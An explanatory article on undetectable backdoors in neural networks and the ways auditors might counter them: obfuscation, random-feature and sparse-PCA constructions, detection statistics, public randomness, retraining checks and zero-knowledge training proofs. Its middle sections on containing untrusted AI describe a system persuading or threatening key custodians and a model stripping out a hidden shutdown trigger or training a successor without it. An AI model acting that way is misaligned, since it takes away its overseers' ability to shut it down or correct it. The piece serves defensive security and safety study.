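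The two sides could compromise by hiring an inspector they both trust. An obfuscator takes a circuit C and some random choices r. The firm shows the inspector C and r, and the inspector reruns the obfuscator and checks that the output matches the delivered model bit for bit. Obfuscation never changes a circuit's answers, so no choice of r can turn a clean C into a model with a working backdoor. The undetectability theorem doesn't apply, because it assumes an auditor who doesn't know r. But the inspector still has to decide whether C itself is clean.

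### Hiding something from the AI system

Some AI safety proposals use the same techniques to limit what an AI system can learn or do. In one proposal from 2010, operators encrypt the code of a powerful, untrusted system with FHE and run it on ciphertexts. An efficient observer who could distinguish the system's effects from those of a harmless program would have broken the encryption.

The operators could then give the system a task whose result a computer can check, such as designing a new AI system that passes a formal safety test:

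1. The untrusted system writes its design as a ciphertext.
2. The operators delete the untrusted system and run the safety test homomorphically on the design.
3. They decrypt a single bit, which tells them whether the design passed.
4. If it did, they run the new system, still encrypted, and decrypt only its output.

The untrusted system can influence the operators by choosing among a task's correct answers, but if there is only one, it can only choose whether to give it. The scheme requires a safety test that a computer can carry out, and nobody has one for powerful AI systems. The operators must also keep the key well away from the untrusted system, because a computer that uses the key can leak it through heat or radiation.

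A rule against obfuscated models wouldn't affect this proposal much. The operators have the readable code before they encrypt it, so they can inspect it as closely as they like.

*An AGI kill switch with defined security properties*, a forum post about controlling artificial general intelligence, adds iO to the encryption. The operators would train and run the system under FHE, split the key into n shares, any m of which are enough to use it, and give each share to a different custodian. An obfuscated program would combine the shares and decrypt the system's output, so nobody would see the whole key. With nine custodians and m = 5, any five could cut the system off by destroying their shares. It could keep computing, but it could no longer read anything from the outside world or write anything that people could understand.

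The post itself acknowledges that FHE and iO would make the system too expensive to compete with an ordinary one, and that someone would have to choose the custodians and decide what counts as bad behaviour. Commenters objected that a physical switch in the server room would do nearly the same job. They also considered the custodians a weaker point than the encryption, because the custodians have to read the decrypted output, which the system could use to persuade or threaten them. The proposal's author replied that stolen weights would at least be useless without the key.

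Refusing obfuscated programs would rule out this switch, and we have good reason to be suspicious of the switch. The proof of undetectability applies to any circuit, so whoever builds the program that combines the shares could hide a condition in it that lets them decrypt without the custodians.

Aaronson suggests a good use for backdoors. A developer could train a model to shut itself off when it receives a secret instruction, such as "ROSEBUD456", and hide this behavior in its weights so well that even the model couldn't find it. But he points out that an undetectable backdoor can still be removable. The model could wrap itself in code that overwrites anything resembling a shutdown command, or train a successor without the backdoor. Similarly, the bank can disable some triggers without finding them, by adding noise to its inputs.

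Aaronson would like someone to define a backdoor that a model cannot remove without losing useful abilities. Until researchers know how to build one, the possibility of hiding a shutdown instruction is not a strong argument for accepting obfuscated models.

### A backdoor in the random numbers

A readable network from the firm could still contain a backdoor that no efficient test can find. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that this is possible for networks that use *random Fourier features*. The training method first draws many random numbers and uses them to turn each input into a list of features. It then learns only how much weight to give each feature.

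The dishonest firm follows this method on the data the bank prescribed and changes only how it draws the random numbers. Even if the bank inspects the data, the finished network and the random numbers, it can't efficiently detect the change, assuming that certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case.

Goldwasser and colleagues have a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units. It relies on the difficulty of *sparse PCA*, the statistical problem of deciding whether a set of random vectors varies slightly more along one secret direction that has only a few nonzero coordinates. This guarantee is weaker than those in the earlier sections because an auditor's advantage approaches zero as the network grows, but may not shrink fast enough to count as negligible.

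Bogdanov and colleagues describe a weakness that Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn later noticed in the first of these backdoors. Someone without the key can efficiently find even stronger adversarial examples than the key provides, so the firm's customers would be paying for something they could get without the key. This makes the backdoor less useful, but it doesn't by itself give the bank a way to detect it. Aaronson also mentions technical issues with the 2022 paper and writes that further work is needed to clarify the situation.

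### Two inputs with nearly the same output

Bogdanov and colleagues avoid this weakness by proving how much advantage the key gives. The key is the secret vector from the previous section, a list of 1s and −1s that hardly changes the output when added to an input. The network's first layer is again a fixed random matrix that turns n numbers into m. They define the backdoor's *strength* as the smallest distance that any efficient outsider can achieve between the outputs for two different inputs, divided by the largest distance that the key holder ever gets. The key is useful if the strength is above 1.

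Ignoring constants and logarithms, they prove these two bounds:

- The best possible test has an advantage of at most √(m/n).
- The strength is at least 2^(n/m) / (√(nm) × distortion).

The *distortion* measures how unevenly the later layers scale differences between their inputs. If the layers stretch some differences tenfold and halve others, the distortion is 20.

With n = 10,000 and m = 500, the first bound is √0.05, or about 0.22. An auditor who is equally likely to receive an honest or a backdoored network can therefore be right at most about 61% of the time, even with unlimited computing power. The strength is about 470 divided by the distortion, because 2²⁰ is about 1.05 million and √(nm) is about 2,236. If the distortion is 10, the key holder's outputs are at least 47 times closer together than any that an outsider can produce.

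In practice the distortion may be much larger than that. Bogdanov and colleagues use an activation function called leaky ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and typically multiplies negative ones by 0.01. Each leaky ReLU layer can therefore increase the distortion by a factor of 100. After two such layers the distortion could be 10,000, and the strength would only be guaranteed to be at least 0.047, which is too low to be useful.

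A narrower first layer improves both bounds. With m = 250, the auditor's advantage is at most 0.16, and the strength is about 700 million divided by the distortion. However, the rest of the network then receives only 250 numbers instead of 500, which may make it less accurate.

The networks that Bogdanov and colleagues trained on pictures of clothing are too small for these bounds to be very informative. The first layer turns 784 pixels into 256 numbers, for which the formulas give an advantage of 0.57 and a strength of 0.02, even before dividing by the distortion. Bogdanov and colleagues also tested the first layer on its own, with n = 100 and m = 10. It mapped the secret vector to a length of about 10⁻¹⁰, while the best of three search algorithms got down to only 0.03. This backdoor is much stronger than the theorem guarantees, but making it so strong means giving up the guarantee against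 auditors with unlimited computing power. Bogdanov and colleagues think efficient tests would still fail to detect it, though they haven't proved this.

An auditor can gain a small advantage by squaring all the numbers in the first layer and adding them up. With n = 10,000 and m = 500, the total for an honest network averages 5 million and typically varies by about 3,200. The average for a backdoored network is about 500 lower, so an auditor who tests one network can guess correctly about 53% of the time. But if a firm sold 400 networks with separately drawn first layers and put a backdoor in all of them, an auditor who added up the totals could be right about 94% of the time. Pooling evidence wouldn't help against the backdoors that rely on iO, because the auditor's advantage is negligible even after polynomially many samples.

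The key also gives its holder less control than the signature backdoor does. If the bank's model rejects an application, it will almost certainly reject the altered version too, so the firm can't use the key to sell approvals. The danger is greater for systems meant to detect differences. For example, a program that compares the network's outputs for two images might treat an altered image as a match for the original.

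An honest trainer could prove that a network is theirs by publishing the same secret vector. Anyone could then check it by running the network once on the vector and once on all zeros. Nobody else can efficiently find a vector that passes this check. This works only once, because everyone then knows the vector, but cryptographic proofs that keep it secret would allow repeated use.

### Modern image classifiers

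Most networks in use today don't have a fixed random layer, because training adjusts all of their weights. Two papers from May 2026 describe backdoors for these networks, but with weaker guarantees.

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, start from an already trained image classifier and change only its last few layers. They prove that, if sparse PCA is hard, no efficient test can tell the result from a clean reference model with a constant advantage. But their reference model is a copy of the original classifier with random noise added, not the original itself.

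The bank can therefore respond much as it did to obfuscation. If honest firms don't add noise to their finished networks, a bank that can recognize the noise can reject both the backdoored model and the reference. The theorem doesn't show that the noise is hard to recognize. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar objection, that the noisy weights no longer follow a naturally occurring distribution.

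Choudhary and colleagues tested the backdoor on three kinds of network and three sets of images. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, the trigger worked at least 93% of the time on average. On a set of traffic sign images with 43 categories, it worked 61% to 75% of the time.

They also tried three existing detectors on ten backdoored models and ten noisy references for each combination of network and images. The detectors' average advantage was 0.12. One detector, UNICORN, reached 0.5 in two of the nine combinations, and another usually flagged either every model or none.

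Accuracy might reveal the backdoor better than any of these detectors. A network called ResNet-18 and its noisy reference both classified 86.8% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly, but the backdoored version got only 78.3% right. An auditor who knew how accurate an honest ResNet-18 should be could use this gap as a test. The gap doesn't contradict the theorem, which only describes what happens as the layers become very wide, but it shows that we can infer little from the theorem about networks of this size. For vision transformers, a newer type of network, the gap was at most 1.4 percentage points.

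Further training removed the backdoor from only some models. Choudhary and colleagues retrained the altered layers on a small set of clean images (about 500 for CIFAR-10). After 20 passes through these images, the trigger's success rate fell from 80% to 3% in one ResNet-18, but it was still above 99% in two of the CIFAR-10 networks. Retraining also restored most of the lost accuracy, often after a single pass, so a bank could easily believe it had repaired a model that still contained the backdoor.

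Eggen and colleagues compare the backdoored network with what ordinary training produces, which is the comparison the bank cares about. They strengthen a direction that the network has already learned for telling two categories apart, rather than using a random secret direction. Detecting the change means deciding which of two unknown distributions the weights came from. They conjecture, without proof, that this is infeasible in practice.

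They also assume that the auditor has no clean version of the model for comparison. Their backdoor survived five standard defences, including adding noise to the weights and removing units that clean images don't activate, except when the defence made the model unusable.

Neither paper tested language models. Eggen and colleagues mention earlier work by Draguns and others, who built small language models with backdoors that no efficient attacker can trigger without the key, even with access to all the weights. But that construction doesn't hide that the model contains a backdoor.

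### Drawing the random numbers in public

An auditor who can't rely on the finished weights can look at how the firm produced them. The 2022 backdoors for random features and the backdoor by Bogdanov and colleagues work only if the firm chooses the network's random numbers itself. Goldwasser and colleagues list three ways to prevent this. The bank can supply the random numbers, the firm can prove that it drew them correctly, or several independent servers can generate them together.

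In the third method, each server picks a random string and publishes a *commitment* to it, a value that fixes the string without revealing it. Once all the servers have committed, they reveal their strings and combine them with XOR. If three servers reveal 0110, 1011 and 1100, the result is 0001. The result is random as long as one server picked its string honestly, because the others had to commit before they could see that string.

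A pseudorandom generator can then stretch this result into the whole first layer. In the example with n = 10,000 and m = 500, the layer has 5 million numbers. The bank can regenerate them on an ordinary computer in about a second and check that the delivered network contains the same numbers. To get a key for this layer, the firm would have to find one for a matrix it didn't choose. The security proof of Bogdanov and colleagues assumes that no efficient algorithm can do this.

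Public random numbers therefore stop this kind of backdoor with almost no extra effort, but they don't stop a firm from altering the weights after training, as in the two papers on image classifiers. The bank can't check those weights against the public numbers, because training has changed them.

### Repeating the training run

If the firm hands over its data, its training program and all of its random numbers, an auditor can repeat the training and compare the results, which would reveal any later change to the weights. The main drawback is that a full repetition takes as much computing as the original run. The auditor also needs to see the training data, which the firm may want to keep secret.

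Rounding complicates the comparison. Different processors may add the same numbers in a different order and round the sums differently, and these small errors can grow over many steps. The auditor has to either make the second run round exactly as the first did or accept small differences, which would give the firm some room to hide changes.

If the firm saves the weights at regular intervals during training, the auditor can repeat only some of the intervals, which takes less computation. This works well against a firm that cheats often, for instance by skipping much of the training, but badly against a backdoor that takes a single edit. If the firm saves the weights 1,000 times and makes the edit in one interval, an auditor who repeats 50 random intervals has a 5% chance of finding it. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to repeat 950.

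Even an auditor who repeats all of the training will miss backdoors that come from the data, because if the firm added poisoned examples, the auditor's run will learn the same backdoor. Relying on poisoned examples still limits the firm, since by Kaneko's theorem it can't use them to install a trigger rule that is too hard for an efficient procedure to learn.

Goldwasser and colleagues see a more serious limit. These checks work if the bank knows which training method it wants and pays the firm only for the computing. But many customers hire a firm for its expertise and let it choose the data, the architecture and the training program. The auditor can then confirm that the firm followed its own plan, but has no independent standard for judging whether the plan was honest.

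### Proving how a model was trained

A *zero-knowledge proof* can convince an auditor that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The firm commits to its training data and weights, then proves that running the training program on that data produces those weights. The auditor learns neither the data nor the weights and doesn't have to repeat the training run.

The difficulty is producing the proof. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that proving a training run is much harder than proving a single answer, because training takes far more computation, often involves random choices, and proceeds in steps that each depend on the one before. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system called Kaizen needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image classifier. At that rate, a run of 10,000 steps would take about 104 days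 to prove.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reduces the computation needed by proving only fine-tuning, the additional training that adapts an existing language model to a task, and by updating only a small number of parameters. In its smaller setting, proving a step on 2,048 tokens takes about 17 seconds, so proving 10,000 steps would take about two days. The auditor can check the final proof on a laptop in less than 0.2 seconds.

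In Liang and colleagues' method, the firm commits to the finished weights before the auditor chooses some test texts, because a firm that knew the texts in advance could adapt the model to them. The firm then runs the model on the texts and proves that the score it reports is correct for the committed weights, without having to prove how it trained the model.

| System | What the firm proves | Time to produce the proof | Tampering it would miss |
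|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | Every step of training an image classifier | About 15 minutes per step | Poisoned training data |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | Fine-tuning that updates few parameters | 17 to 31 seconds per step | A backdoor in the model before fine-tuning |
| *zkLLMPoT* | The model's score on the auditor's texts | 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, counting only the operations tested | Any backdoor whose trigger isn't in those texts |

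The last system needs the least computation because the amount doesn't depend on the length of the training run. But it gives the auditor little more than black-box access, so a model with a signature backdoor would pass the audit. The proof can still prevent a firm from showing the auditor one model and delivering another, as long as the customer can check the delivered model against the same commitment.

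A proof of the full training run must also cover the random numbers. Otherwise, a firm could plant the random-feature backdoor of 2022 and still produce a valid proof, because it did follow the training method on the agreed data. The auditor also needs a way to examine the data, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes a system for this called ZkAudit. The firm first proves that its committed weights resulted from training on its committed data. Auditors can later ask it to compute a function of the weights or the data and prove the result. For example, they could ask how many training examples contain a suspicious phrase, but they have to know what to look for.

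In theory, such proofs could also remove the need to refuse obfuscated models. The firm would commit to its trained circuit C, prove that C came from an agreed training run, and prove that the delivered model is an obfuscation of C. The second proof would replace the trusted inspector, so nobody outside the firm would need to see C or the random choices r. For a language model, the firm would have to prove that it carried out billions of training operations correctly and then obfuscated the result correctly. Nobody can yet obfuscate a language model, even without a proof.
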